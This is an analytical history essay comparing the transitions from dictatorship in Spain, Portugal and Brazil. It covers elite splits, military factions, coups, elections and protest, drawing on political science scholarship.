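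Suárez first explained the plan to the army's senior commanders, on September 8, 1976. They accepted it and asked for guarantees of Spain's unity. Sánchez-Cuenca describes Suárez as deliberately vague about whether he would legalize the Communists. Two weeks later the deputy prime minister, General Fernando de Santiago, resigned because he thought the changes went too far. Suárez replaced him with General Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, a firmer supporter of democracy. The National Council of the Movimiento then proposed amendments that would have gutted the law, but its opinion was only advisory and Suárez ignored most of it.

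The Cortes debated the law from November 16 to 18. José María Fernández de la Vega, a hardliner, complained that Franco had tied everything up securely against the opposition but not against his own people, who were now untying the knot. The law's defenders replied that Franco's rules allowed amendment and that the new law was merely an eighth Fundamental Law.

The main threat came from Alianza Popular, a new party of former ministers that Fraga had helped to found. It wanted a majority electoral system, under which it expected to win, and Time reported that more than a hundred deputies would abstain unless they got one. Their abstention would have denied the law the two-thirds majority it needed. The government could not agree, because the opposition might have boycotted an election without proportional representation. Instead, it offered to make each province a constituency with a minimum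 number of seats, and to exclude parties below a certain share of the vote. These rules favored larger parties and conservative rural areas. Before settling, the government asked through a go-between whether the opposition would accept them, and the opposition did.

The law passed by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions. Opposition parties asked voters to boycott the December 15 referendum because the government had not negotiated the reform with them. Turnout still reached 77.7 percent, with 94.1 percent of voters in favor and 2.5 percent against. Sánchez Navarro cautions that the government controlled the media and put pressure on voters. Turnout in the Basque Country was only 53.9 percent, according to Sánchez-Cuenca.

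### Why deputies voted to end their own chamber

During the debate Dionisio Martín Sanz, who opposed the law, told his colleagues that their arguments about electoral systems were really about how to get back into the chamber. They laughed and applauded. The votes partly support his claim. Deputies who represented families or municipalities, and who were often well known in their provinces, were more likely to vote for the law than those who owed their seats to the Movimiento or the official union. Soldiers had the least to gain from elections, and Sánchez Navarro counts 13 no votes among the 28 military men in the Cortes.

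But only 85 of the 531 deputies, or 16 percent, stood in 1977 for Alianza Popular or for Suárez's new party, the Union of the Democratic Center. Of Suárez's 31 candidates from the old Cortes, 27 won seats, compared with 10 of Alianza Popular's 54. The deputies could not have foreseen these results in November 1976, when many expected Alianza Popular to dominate the new parliament. Even so, ambition doesn't explain why some of them had resisted Arias's reforms, which threatened their careers less.

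Deputies with secure jobs outside politics also voted yes. Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez studied the 159 deputies who were career state employees and could return to their posts. More than 87 percent of the civilians among them supported the law, including all 38 university teachers. No one under 55 in the group voted against it. Men that young had no clear adult memory of the civil war that hardliners invoked to justify the regime.

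Sánchez-Cuenca argues that most deputies cared less about the law than about ending up on the losing side, and voted yes because they expected the others to do so. In Przeworski's model of an insider deciding whether to break ranks, a change in expectations can likewise change the decision without any change in preferences. Several things led deputies to expect the law to pass. The king and the army's leaders had accepted the plan, and newspapers predicted that it would pass. Deputies had to vote by name on the whole law, so they could not approve some reforms and block others as they had under Arias. Ministers canvassed them one by one, and one senior official later recalled taking charge of about sixty.

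Suárez also started with considerable support. Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez count 257 deputies who backed the reforms of both governments, which left him fewer than a hundred votes short of a two-thirds majority. They attribute much of this support to habit, since the Cortes had rarely defied a government. They also found that 21 of the 44 state employees who opposed the penal code bill in July voted for the Law for Political Reform in November. This looks like the coordination Sánchez-Cuenca describes, but some of the 21 were lawyers who may have objected in July to the bill's irregular procedure.

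Some deputies feared the alternative to reform. Colomer argues that Suárez could threaten the hardliners with joining the opposition's rupture. Sánchez-Cuenca finds no evidence of such a threat and doubts that anyone would have believed it, because Suárez insisted on legal continuity. He does accept that many Francoists feared what would follow a second failed reform. If they already thought a rupture might come, Suárez did not need to threaten them with one.

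### The Communists, the election and the Moncloa Pacts

The law did not settle whether the Communist Party could compete. Hardliners regarded the party as the enemy they had defeated in the civil war, but an election without it would have lacked credibility in Spain and abroad. The party's leader, Santiago Carrillo, had secretly returned from exile, and police arrested him in December 1976 and released him after about a week. In January 1977 far-right gunmen killed five people at a labor lawyers' office on Atocha Street in Madrid. The Communists organized a huge funeral march, held in near silence, which weakened the claim that they could not be trusted with public order.

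Suárez and Carrillo had already exchanged messages through José Mario Armero, a lawyer and news executive. On February 27 they met secretly at Armero's house outside Madrid. Suárez wanted the Communists to accept the monarchy and the national flag, and Carrillo wanted them to run in the election under their own name. The government legalized the party on April 9, during the Easter holiday, and a few days later its leaders publicly accepted the king and the flag. The navy minister resigned. The army's senior council announced its disgust but said it would obey. Many officers believed Suárez had deceived them in September. Arias, who had voted for the reform, ran for the Senate in protest.

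In the election of June 15, 1977, Suárez's party won 34.4 percent of the vote and 165 of the 350 seats. The Socialists won 118 seats, the Communists 20 and Alianza Popular 16. The electoral rules that Alianza Popular had extracted gave it under 5 percent of the seats for 8.3 percent of the vote. Sánchez-Cuenca dates the consensus politics of Spain's transition from this result. Left and right had won similar support, and Suárez had no majority, so he needed other parties to write a constitution and deal with an economic crisis. The new parliament passed an amnesty law in October.

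The parties signed the Moncloa Pacts the same month. With prices rising by about 25 percent a year, the left agreed to hold wage increases to around 22 percent and to base them on expected rather than past inflation, which reduced many workers' purchasing power. In return, the government promised tax reform, more spending on unemployment benefits, schools and pensions, and laws to protect civil liberties. Alianza Popular signed the economic agreement but not the political one. The parties negotiated the pacts, but to make the wage limit work they needed the unions, especially the Workers' Commissions, a large federation close to the Communists.

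Labor kept its side of the bargain only for a time. Gimeno Igual (2022), in *1979*, shows that fewer working days were lost to strikes in 1978, although almost a million more people took part in them. Communist deputies tried and failed to obtain a code of workers' rights, and employers resisted any law that gave unions power inside firms. When the parties could not agree on a new pact, the government limited wage rises to 11 to 14 percent by decree. More than 5.7 million workers struck in 1979, and 18.9 million working days were lost.

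### The coup attempt of February 1981

Some officers never accepted the settlement. Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, a militarized police force, joined a plot in 1978 and was sentenced to only seven months in prison. Terrorist attacks by the Basque group ETA, many of them on soldiers and police, strengthened the plotters' argument that democracy was destroying the country. Suárez lost the support of much of his party and announced his resignation in January 1981.

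On February 23, 1981, as the Congress voted on Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez's successor, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero entered the chamber with about two hundred armed Civil Guards and took the deputies hostage. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. General Alfonso Armada, a former secretary general of the king's household, hoped to lead an emergency government, and the plotters told other commanders that the king approved. The king telephoned the regional commanders to deny it. Shortly after one in the morning, he appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to defend the constitution. Most commanders had waited to see what he and their colleagues would do. Tejero surrendered later that day.

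The king could stop the coup partly because Franco had chosen him and he commanded the armed forces. Softliners who led only a party would have had much less authority over military officers. Crowds played little part that night, but several days later more than a million people marched for democracy across Spain.

### Skill or strikes

Many political scientists concluded from Spain that skillful leaders can build a democracy where conditions are uncertain. *To Craft Democracies* (Di Palma 1990) describes how experts had not known what to expect when Franco died. Economic growth favored democracy, but the regime was intact and had prepared its succession. Following Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan, Di Palma concluded that democratization is ultimately a matter of "political crafting", and he saw the negotiated agreement between democratic forces and the old regime as crucial.

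The chronology supports only part of this. Serious negotiation began after the 1977 election, by which time the Francoist Cortes had already given way. Before then, Suárez talked with opposition leaders but refused to bargain over the law, saying they could not speak for people who had not yet voted. The opposition influenced the law's text mainly by insisting on proportional representation. The skill that mattered in 1976 was therefore mostly skill in managing the regime's own members. Sánchez-Cuenca also warns against explaining the result by Suárez's determination, because writers usually infer the determination from the result.

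José María Maravall and Ruth Berins Collier are among the scholars who give more weight to pressure from below. In their view, strikes and protest had made it too difficult to continue the dictatorship, or to settle for the limited reform that Arias offered. Gimeno Igual attributes the same view to Nicolás Sartorius, who was himself a leader of the Workers' Commissions, to Alberto Sabio, and to many other historians since the 1990s. By Gimeno Igual's figures, strikes averaged 81 lost working days per thousand employees in 1963 to 1975 and about 1,710 in 1976 to 1979. But the second average cannot measure the pressure on Suárez in 1976, because it includes 1979, the peak year, when Spain already had a democratic constitution.

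In Sánchez-Cuenca's monthly data, strikes and demonstrations stayed at similar levels from June to November 1976, fairly low compared with the first quarter. A general strike on November 12 drew more workers than any since Franco's death but did not paralyze the country. A rise in protest therefore cannot explain why the Cortes accepted more from Suárez than from Arias. Protest can still explain why both governments proposed reforms at all, and why deputies worried about what would happen if the second attempt failed.

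Suárez won the vote in the Cortes without an agreement with anyone outside the regime, but he needed popular support afterward. Voters in the referendum gave him a mandate that neither the bunker nor the opposition could match. The Socialists and Communists made the June 1977 election credible by taking part. The Communists also accepted the monarchy, which protected the king, on whom Suárez relied to control the army. After the election, the left voted for the constitution and, for about a year, accepted some restraint on wages.

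## Portugal, 1974 to 1976: a coup by junior officers

A group of captains and majors overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in a single day, nineteen months before Franco died. Nobody in the government arranged the change. The officers fit awkwardly into a theory about splits among rulers because they held no political office and ranked too low to bargain with the opposition on the regime's behalf. O'Donnell and Schmitter nevertheless applied their general rule about divided regimes to Portugal.

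### Caetano's limited opening

António de Oliveira Salazar led the regime from the early 1930s until he became incapacitated in 1968. Marcello Caetano, a law professor who had written much of the regime's legislation, succeeded him as prime minister. As Maxwell describes in *The Transition in Portugal*, Caetano let two prominent exiles return, the bishop of Oporto and the socialist lawyer Mário Soares. He also renamed the secret police and the censorship. In 1969 the regime's political movement put a handful of liberals on its list for the National Assembly, including Francisco Sá Carneiro and Francisco Balsemão.

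These deputies, often called the "liberal wing", were willing to support Caetano if he worked with them toward gradual democratization. He soon retreated from reform, and they resigned their seats in protest. Fernandes (2007), in *Authoritarian Regimes and Pro-Democracy Semi-Oppositions*, studies these years using Juan Linz's idea of a semi-opposition, a group that criticizes a regime while remaining willing to work within it. The liberals were softliners, but unlike Fernández-Miranda in Spain, they had only a few seats in a weak assembly.

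Maxwell thinks that when Caetano lost the liberals, he lost his chance of an independent base and then depended on hardliners who distrusted him. Senior officers had opposed his appointment because he had once suggested turning the empire into a federation. The president, Admiral Américo Tomás, appointed him on condition that he defend the African colonies, and warned that the armed forces would otherwise intervene.

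### The colonial wars and the captains' movement

Guerrillas began fighting Portuguese rule in Angola in 1961, and the war soon spread to Portuguese Guinea and Mozambique. By 1974 one in four Portuguese men of military age was in the armed forces, and the army had about 135,000 of its 170,000 soldiers in Africa. Applications to the Military Academy fell by 80 percent between 1961 and 1969. The army filled the gap with conscripted officers, many of them former students who had suffered under the regime. A shrinking group of career officers did much of the fighting, and some of them faced a fifth two-year tour. One captain complained that he had earned less commanding a company in Mozambique than a local barber did.

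In 1973 the government tried to persuade conscripted captains to stay in the army. Decree-Law 353/73 offered them permanent commissions after a two-semester course and let them count all their previous service toward seniority. Since the army promoted officers by seniority alone, the former conscripts would overtake career officers who had spent years at the academy and in Africa. The career officers began to organize. In August the government exempted majors and higher ranks from the decree, but this only made the career captains more determined. It withdrew the decree in December and raised officers' pay, but by then the protesters had formed the Armed Forces Movement, or MFA, and committed themselves to overthrowing the regime.

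The MFA had fewer than 200 members in a corps of about 1,600 middle-ranking officers. A committee of fifteen ran it, with one group planning the uprising and another writing a political program. Major Ernesto Melo Antunes, who wrote much of the program, had at first dismissed the protest as "a reactionary cooperative in defense of privilege". Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, who led the military planning, had studied guerrilla ideas while working on psychological warfare in Guinea. The members agreed on little except that the war had to end. They avoided the civilian opposition because the secret police had infiltrated it.

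Two factions of generals took an interest in the MFA. In December 1973 the right-wing general Kaúlza de Arriaga asked it to help him seize power from Caetano, and it refused. The refusal reassured the government and drew the movement closer to Generals Francisco da Costa Gomes and António de Spínola. In February 1974 Spínola published *Portugal and the Future*, which openly criticized the government's policy in Africa and proposed a federation with the colonies. He sent a signed copy to Soares, who was in exile in Paris. Spínola came closer than any other senior figure in the regime to being a softliner looking for allies outside it, but the captains had started plotting before his book appeared.

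Most of the people outside the regime who helped to divide it lived in Africa. The independence movements there had kept the army at war for thirteen years, and the war caused the shortage of captains that led the government to issue the decree. In Portugal, prices were rising by more than 30 percent a year and labor unrest had spread to civil servants. Maxwell nevertheless stresses that no mass movement brought the regime down and that the clandestine parties of the left played a negligible part.

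### 25 April 1974

A first attempt failed in March. An infantry unit at Caldas da Rainha rebelled, but loyal troops, including Spínola's old regiment, easily put the rising down, and the secret police arrested two hundred officers and men.

The MFA tried again in the early hours of April 25, using small forces to seize key points. At about 7 a.m., a single artillery company closed the bridge over the Tagus. According to Câmara Municipal de Lisboa's *25 Lugares de Abril* (2020), this kept hostile troops out of Lisbon and let in cavalry from Estremoz to join the rebels. Caetano had taken refuge in a barracks on the Largo do Carmo that belonged to the Republican Guard, a militarized police force. Captain Fernando Salgueiro Maia surrounded the barracks with an armored column. His men fired several volleys at the building, but Sul Informação reports that he had ordered them to shoot back only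 if fired on directly.

The rebels advised people to stay at home, but Museu do Aljube's *April 25, 1974* recounts that people came out to support the soldiers. In an account reproduced by CERMTRI, an archive of revolutionary movements, Maia recalled that residents of the square showed his men the barracks' exits and opened their balconies and roofs to them. Another crowd surrounded the headquarters of the secret police, who shot four people dead. Caetano surrendered to Spínola rather than to a captain, and told him he was frightened by the idea of "power loose in the street". The crowd on the square then refused to disperse, and according to Museu RTP's *April 25*, the armored vehicle carrying Caetano away had trouble getting through.

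Hardly anyone fought for the regime. Maxwell explains that the government believed it had satisfied the officers in December, and that the secret police were watching the unions and the far right. The army depended on middle-ranking officers to lead its troops, so the generals had few people they could rely on to lead a counterattack. These facts explain the government's surprise better than they explain why so few units defended it, when loyal units had moved against rebels with the same grievances in March. The public response may have deterred officers in some places, since attacking Maia's column would have meant firing through a cheering crowd.

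Maxwell concludes that the crowds followed the coup rather than causing it, but made it irreversible. They also took it further than many of its organizers had planned. The new military junta, led by Spínola, promised elections, freed political prisoners, legalized free unions and dissolved the secret police. Hundreds of labor disputes then broke out. The Communists, the only party with a strong organization, won control of many unions and town councils within weeks.

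### The victors divide

Spínola wanted to leave Africa gradually, while the MFA wanted to leave at once. Costa Pinto, in *The democratisation of Portugal and its legacies*, identifies this disagreement as the main reason the generals and the movement fell out. Each side looked for civilian support. Spínola hoped to strengthen his position through popular acclaim and the new Popular Democratic Party, which Sá Carneiro and other former liberal deputies had founded. He also brought the Communist leader, Álvaro Cunhal, into the government, expecting the Communist Party to restrain strikers. The party did urge restraint, but it allied itself with the MFA's radical wing.

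In July 1974 Colonel Vasco Gonçalves, who sympathized with the Communists, became prime minister, and the MFA set up its own security command, COPCON, under Carvalho. Spínola's supporters planned a large demonstration in Lisbon for September 28. Communist pickets blocked the roads into the city with COPCON's help, and two days later Spínola resigned as president and Costa Gomes replaced him.

On March 11, 1975, Spínola was involved in a failed coup, which gave the radicals their opportunity. The MFA created a Council of the Revolution, which kept constitutional powers until 1982. It also nationalized the banks, and with them much of Portuguese industry and most of the press. Most officers at a meeting on the night of the coup attempt wanted to cancel or postpone the elections to the Constituent Assembly, which was to write a new constitution. Castaño (2024), in *A pacted transition?*, reports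 that only Costa Gomes's strong opposition stopped them. The parties were so afraid that the elections would not be held that on April 11 they signed a pact accepting military supremacy for at least three years.

### The 1975 election and the revolt in the north

The radical officers asked citizens to cast blank ballots. When Portugal voted on April 25, 1975, turnout reached 91.7 percent, and only about 7 percent of the ballots were blank or spoiled. The parties that wanted a pluralist democracy together won 72 percent of the vote.

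| Party | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Socialists | 37.9% |
| Popular Democrats | 26.4% |
| Communists | 12.5% |
| Social Democratic Center (conservative) | 7.6% |
| Portuguese Democratic Movement (allied with the Communists) | 4.1% |

The election did not change the government. Cunhal told the Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci that elections had little or nothing to do with the dynamics of a revolution, and promised that Portugal would have no parliament. But radical officers could no longer plausibly claim to speak for the people, and their rivals in the MFA could point to a majority. Frank Carlucci, the American ambassador, said a year later that he thought the election had "turned the situation around".

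The election also showed where opponents of the revolution lived. The Communists drew most of their votes from the industrial towns south of Lisbon and from the Alentejo, a southern region of large estates and landless laborers. Laborers there had occupied 22,000 hectares before the election and occupied another 281,000 in August and September. In the north and center, where many families owned small farms and the Catholic Church was strong, people feared that their land would be taken next. On July 13 more than 10,000 Catholics demonstrated in Aveiro after radicals seized the Church's radio station, and farmers in Rio Maior wrecked the local Communist headquarters. In August crowds burned or sacked at least 49 Communist offices.

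The Socialists left the government in July, the Popular Democrats followed, and both held large rallies against Gonçalves. Within the army, Melo Antunes and eight other members of the Council of the Revolution, known as the Group of Nine, objected to a minority "vanguard" imposing its program on the country. Writers usually call these officers moderates, meaning that they accepted the election results, although they also considered themselves leftists. Army units in the north stopped obeying their commander, an ally of Gonçalves, and put themselves under the commander of the central military region, who belonged to the Nine. Gonçalves lost office on August 29.

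Palacios Cerezales (2017) argues in *Civil Resistance and Democracy in the Portuguese Revolution* that the rallies and riots strengthened moderate leaders and reversed the balance of power within the military. The timing supports this argument, since the Nine moved against Gonçalves after the protests had begun. But other pressures also helped the moderates. Western governments made economic aid depend on political conduct, and the Associated Press reported in September that the CIA had been sending the Socialists between $2 million and $10 million a month. Discipline was also breaking down in the radical regiments, which alarmed even left-wing officers.

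On November 25, 1975, paratroopers whose officers had left them rebelled in support of the radical left. Forces under Colonel António Ramalho Eanes put down the revolt, and the Communists abandoned their allies. In February 1976 the parties and the Council of the Revolution replaced the first pact with a second, which abolished the MFA's assembly and let voters elect the president directly. The Constituent Assembly approved a constitution in April, and Eanes won the presidency in June with 61.6 percent of the vote.

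In Portugal, the search for popular allies came mostly after the dictatorship fell. The captains did not need voters or protesters to overthrow Caetano, but they needed them a year later, when the army had split and no faction could rely on its troops to obey.

### Armies that act outside their hierarchy

The political scientist Robert Fishman explained the contrast with Spain by distinguishing the regime, which decides who governs, from the state, which administers and coerces. As Castaño summarizes him, the divisions in Spain were within the regime, while those in Portugal were within the state, specifically its armed forces. O'Donnell and Schmitter's rule covers Portugal only if the captains count as part of the regime, but then almost any successful coup would confirm the rule.

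In *Actors and Contexts*, Linz and Stepan give another reason why rank matters. They call a military hierarchical when its senior commanders control it as an institution, and nonhierarchical when colonels, majors or other officers act outside the chain of command. If the commanders of a hierarchical military government decide that staying in power would harm the institution more than leaving, they can negotiate an exit together and keep privileges afterward. When a nonhierarchical group governs and gets into trouble, the rest of the military has a strong incentive to remove it and restore the normal chain of command. The rest of the military is also more willing to see the group's members punished, because they broke the institution's rules.

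Portugal's dictatorship was led by civilians, so the distinction between softliners and hardliners applies to the coup and the governments that followed. Linz and Stepan warn that a nonhierarchical coup sets one part of the state against another, and they consider procedural democracy the least likely result. An interim government may claim that its role in overthrowing the dictatorship entitles it to carry out fundamental reforms before elections. Early elections matter because without them nobody can tell whether the government represents the majority. The MFA came close to taking this dangerous course in March 1975. The officers around Eanes later acted much as the theory would predict, defeating the radicals and then restoring military discipline and hierarchy.

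The old rulers gained little protection during the transition. Castaño points out that Portugal's pacts were between the parties and the officers who had overthrown the dictatorship, and that the opposition and the former elite made no pact. He also cites Casper's finding that only two of 24 transitions, one of them Portugal's, reached a consolidated democracy through extreme conflict.

Nancy Bermeo used "myths of moderation" for the belief that ordinary people must restrain their demands if a transition is to succeed. She argued that democracy does not require such restraint. Portugal strongly supports her argument. Workers seized estates and factories and their opponents burned party offices, yet two years after the coup the country had a constitution and an elected parliament. In a later work on Portugal, *Interests, Inequality, and Illusion in the Choice for Fair Elections*, Bermeo found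 that parties and other groups that crossed class lines mattered more than classes did, and that political actors' misperceptions had large effects on the institutions they chose.

Portugal offers less support for the idea that a transition can do without restraint among leaders. In the autumn of 1975, workers besieged the Constituent Assembly and members of the government inside the parliament building. The commandos wanted to clear the crowd by force, but Costa Gomes held them back because he feared a civil war.

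## Brazil, 1974 to 1985: a slow opening run by the generals

Whereas captains acting outside the chain of command overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, Brazil's top generals began the opening themselves, partly because they were losing control of lower-ranking officers. General Ernesto Geisel became president in March 1974, ten years after the army seized power. His chief political adviser, General Golbery do Couto e Silva, wanted a liberalization that would be "slow, gradual and sure". Brazilians waited eleven years for a civilian president and almost sixteen to elect one directly.

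The regime had kept more civilian institutions than its neighbors. The high command chose each president for a fixed term, and Congress or an electoral college ratified the choice. Two legal parties, the pro-government ARENA and the opposition Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB), contested legislative elections. But Institutional Act No. 5, issued in December 1968, let the president close Congress and remove elected politicians, and suspended habeas corpus for political offenses.

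### The army and its security services

In 1964 Golbery had founded the National Information Service, or SNI, the regime's main intelligence agency. Around 1970 the army added interrogation centers, known as DOI-CODI, where soldiers worked alongside police. The centers formally belonged to the regional army commands, but their officers often acted without asking the generals above them. By 1974 the centers had crushed the urban guerrilla groups they were created to fight, but their officers kept arresting and torturing people.

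Alfred Stepan, in *Rethinking Military Politics*, explains the opening by distinguishing the generals who governed, the military as a professional institution, and a "security community" that ran intelligence and repression. The security community had become a danger to the other two because it operated outside the chain of command on which they depended. The softliners Geisel and Golbery could not easily suppress it from within, since hardliners elsewhere in the army would defend it. On this account, they sought help outside the regime against their own subordinates by relaxing censorship and tolerating criticism from bishops, lawyers and journalists.

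Career officers had other reasons to welcome a change. Stepan and Fitzpatrick (1985), in *Civil-Military Relations and Democracy*, report that many resented the SNI for keeping files on them and influencing their promotions. Military spending also fell from 1.4 percent of national product in 1972 to 0.7 percent in 1981. At least five serving generals and admirals complained about the cuts and argued that the armed forces could lobby for money more effectively from outside government. No officer in Chile, Uruguay or Argentina gave Stepan this reason for leaving power.

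Geisel wanted to control the security apparatus more than he wanted to end its methods. A CIA memorandum of April 1974 reported that he had allowed the summary execution of "dangerous subversives" to continue, as long as General João Figueiredo, the head of the SNI, approved the cases. In an interview published with *Brazil's Transition* (Hagopian 2015), the sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso recalls that police arrested and tortured several researchers from his institute. One of Geisel's ministers, a friend of Cardoso's, took a letter of protest to the president, who replied that Cardoso was a communist too.

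Much of the evidence about the factions' motives comes from the officers themselves. In *O Governo Geisel (1974-1979)*, Marinho and Oliveira (2015) treat the officers' memoirs as part of a continuing dispute between hardliners and moderates over how to remember the opening.

### The 1974 election and the deaths in São Paulo

Geisel expected to win a fairly free legislative election in November 1974. The economy had grown by more than 10 percent a year for seven years, and the MDB was so weak that it had considered disbanding in 1972. Some of Cardoso's colleagues thought the left should have nothing to do with an opposition party licensed by the generals. Cardoso disagreed and helped write the party's program, which covered wages, trade unions, women and Black Brazilians as well as torture.

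The MDB won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake and raised its share of the lower house from 28 to 44 percent. Cardoso attributes the result to falling real wages more than to any popular demand for democracy. ARENA kept its majorities, but Geisel did not get the endorsement he wanted from the election.

On October 25, 1975, the journalist Vladimir Herzog died under torture at the DOI-CODI of the Second Army in São Paulo. The army called his death a suicide. The lawyers' association, which Hagopian describes as normally docile, publicly accused the government of torture. Cardinal Paulo Evaristo Arns planned a memorial service in the cathedral with a rabbi and a Presbyterian pastor. A state official warned him that he could cause a massacre, but he went ahead, and the service became the first mass protest against the regime.

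In January 1976 Manoel Fiel Filho, a metalworker, died in the same building. Geisel removed the Second Army's commander, General Ednardo D'Ávila Mello, within days. The timing fits Stepan's argument, because the outcry over Herzog had made a second death much more damaging to the government. But Geisel dismissed the general on his ordinary authority as commander in chief, without bargaining with the protesters.

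### Against the opposition in April, against the hardliners in October

In April 1977, Geisel used Institutional Act No. 5 to close Congress for two weeks and rewrite the electoral rules. The new rules, known as the April package, canceled the direct elections for governor due in 1978. They also had state electoral colleges choose some senators, whom the public nicknamed "bionic," so that the government could not lose the Senate. ARENA kept its congressional majority in 1978, although the MDB again polled well in the more industrial states.

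Six months later Geisel moved against the hardliners. His army minister, General Sílvio Frota, opposed the liberalization and was preparing to run for president. The encyclopedia article *1977 Brazilian military crisis* recounts that the two men had also clashed over the removal of D'Ávila Mello. On October 12, 1977, Geisel called Frota to a short meeting and dismissed him. Frota tried to assemble the army's senior commanders, but they went to the presidential palace instead. General Fernando Belfort Bethlem replaced Frota as minister.

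Frota's dismissal was the softliners' most important victory over the hardliners, and they won it without civilian help. The generals obeyed Geisel because he was their superior and had sought their support beforehand, much as Spanish commanders later obeyed the king. Stepan's counterweight may have mattered earlier, by discrediting the interrogation centers that Frota's supporters defended, but it did not decide the confrontation.

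With Frota gone, Geisel could choose his own successor. Cardoso and others in the opposition tried to widen the split in the army by running a dissident four-star general, Euler Bentes Monteiro, against Figueiredo in the 1978 electoral college. They knew he would lose, but Cardoso told the MDB's leader, Ulysses Guimarães, that they could not beat a military regime without also "breaking them from within". Figueiredo won, and Institutional Act No. 5 expired on December 31, 1978.

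### Strikes, bombs and the elections of 1982

Autoworkers in the industrial suburbs of São Paulo stopped work in May 1978, though strikes were effectively illegal. Their leader, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, came from outside the Communist Party and at first opposed all political parties, so the government viewed him favorably. The strikes started over pay, but according to Cardoso, union lawyers and others helped turn the economic demands into claims about rights. Far larger strikes followed in 1979. When metalworkers struck for 41 days in 1980, the government took over their union and jailed Lula for a month, but it could not restore the quiet labor relations of the early 1970s.

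Figueiredo kept to the planned opening. In 1979 he signed an amnesty that also covered the regime's own agents, and he ended the two-party system, hoping to divide the opposition. ARENA became the PDS, and the MDB became the PMDB, which soon had four rivals for the opposition vote, among them Lula's Workers' Party. The government had encouraged a moderate opposition party led by Tancredo Neves as a rival to the PMDB, but in 1981 it overreached by banning electoral alliances. Neves's party then dissolved itself, and most of its members rejoined the PMDB.

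Hardliners in the security services tried to stop the opening with bombs. A letter bomb killed a secretary at the national bar association in August 1980. On April 30, 1981, a bomb exploded too early in a car at Riocentro, a convention center in Rio de Janeiro where thousands were attending a May Day concert. It killed an army sergeant and seriously wounded a captain, both from the local DOI-CODI. An army inquiry blamed left-wing terrorists, and Figueiredo let its findings stand. Golbery left the government that August. The softliners had shown that they would not punish their colleagues, but the explosion had exposed the bombers, and the bombing campaign faded.

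In November 1982 Brazilians elected state governors directly for the first time since 1965. The government required voters to choose the same party at every level, expecting its local strength to help its national candidates. Opposition parties still won 10 of the 22 governorships, in states with three-fifths of the electorate and three-quarters of the country's output. The PDS lost its majority in the lower house, though it kept about two-thirds of the Senate.

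### The campaign for direct elections

The electoral college was due to choose Figueiredo's successor in January 1985, and the government expected to control it. Late in 1983 André Franco Montoro, the new opposition governor of São Paulo, proposed a mass rally to demand a direct election. Cardoso, who then led the state party, doubted that the time was right, and its executive committee called the idea insane. The rally took place outside São Paulo's cathedral on January 25, 1984, and the crowd was too large for the loudspeakers. Millions joined rallies across the country over the next three months, and the army did not intervene. Veiga (2024) cites a poll in which 84 percent of Brazilians wanted to vote for president.

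Congress was considering a constitutional amendment by Dante de Oliveira, a PMDB deputy. On the eve of the vote, the economist Luiz Carlos Bresser-Pereira described the government's countermeasures in *Na Vespera da emenda das diretas* (1984). It had proposed a rival amendment that would delay direct elections by four years, and Figueiredo was telephoning PDS deputies who supported Oliveira's amendment. The government also declared a state of emergency in the capital and banned live broadcasts of the vote. Oliveira (1984) told Congress that drivers all over Brasília had honked their horns in response. According to the magazine Brazzil, the capital's military commander rode among the cars on a white horse and struck them with his whip.

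The amendment needed the votes of 320 of the 479 deputies and fell 22 short. The figures in the table come from Congresso em Foco's *Diretas já 40 anos de uma derrota legislativa com sabor de vitória*, except those for the other parties, which were calculated by subtraction.

| Vote of April 25, 1984 | For | Against | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDS | 55 | 65 | 3 | 112 |
| Other parties | 243 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
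| Total | 298 | 65 | 3 | 113 |

Almost half the deputies from the PDS, the government's party, stayed away. Their absence defeated the amendment as surely as votes against it would have, but spared them from publicly opposing something most of their constituents wanted. Only 65 of the party's 235 deputies openly sided with the government. Even if the amendment had passed the Chamber of Deputies, it would have needed approval from the Senate, which the PDS controlled.

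### The Liberal Front and the electoral college

The opposition now had to decide whether to compete in an indirect election it had spent months denouncing. Cardoso argued that it could win, while Guimarães wanted to keep mobilizing. The PMDB chose to compete and needed a candidate whom government supporters and officers could accept. Guimarães had attacked the military too often to be that candidate. Tancredo Neves, the 74-year-old governor of Minas Gerais, was a conciliator and had more potential support in Congress. The Workers' Party refused to take part.

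The PDS had meanwhile split over its own candidate. Figueiredo had given up trying to manage the succession, and Paulo Maluf, a former governor of São Paulo whom many party leaders detested, won the nomination in August 1984. His opponents, including Vice President Aureliano Chaves and the party's former chairman José Sarney, had already formed a dissident group, the Liberal Front. In return for the Front's support, the PMDB accepted Sarney as Neves's running mate. More than a hundred of the roughly 500 delegates at the PMDB's convention voted against the ticket.

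On January 15, 1985, Neves defeated Maluf by 480 votes to 180, with 26 of the 686 electors abstaining or absent. Roughly 170 of his votes came from the Liberal Front and electors still in the PDS. Without them he would have had about 310, short of the 344 he needed. Neves fell ill the night before his inauguration and died in April. Sarney, who had chaired the dictatorship's party a year earlier, became president.

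### How much the generals controlled

In *The long road to democracy in Brazil*, the historian Leslie Bethell makes a strong case that the military controlled the transition from above. He denies that it was mainly a response to the new unions, the 1982 elections or the direct-elections campaign, though he grants that all three played a part. When the military could no longer count on the electoral college, it backed the deal between the PDS dissidents and the PMDB. In *Transitions to Democracy*, Mainwaring and Eduardo Viola contrast Brazil's "limited and unfinished transition initiated from above" with Argentina's, which followed the regime's collapse.

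Yet Bethell also writes that democracy was never the intended outcome. If so, the generals' control over the start of the process does not explain how it ended. The government meant to hand power to a civilian of its own choosing and repeatedly changed the electoral rules to contain the opposition, but it still lost ground.

Skigin and Pérez-Liñán (2025), in *Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions*, argue that rulers can take this path without making any mistake. In their model, rulers either allow a free election or keep repressing while granting the opposition enough seats to prevent a revolt. Suppose the opposition would win 60 percent of the seats in a free election but would lose the equivalent of 40 percent by revolting. It will settle for 20 percent. If the rulers lose the equivalent of 25 percent by repressing, they are left with 80 − 25 = 55, which is better than the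 40 they would get from a free election. If new unions and parties reduce the opposition's loss from revolt to 20, it will not settle for less than 40 percent. Repression then leaves the rulers with only 60 − 25 = 35, so they do better to allow the election. In general, rulers allow a free election once they would lose more by repressing than the opposition would lose by revolting.

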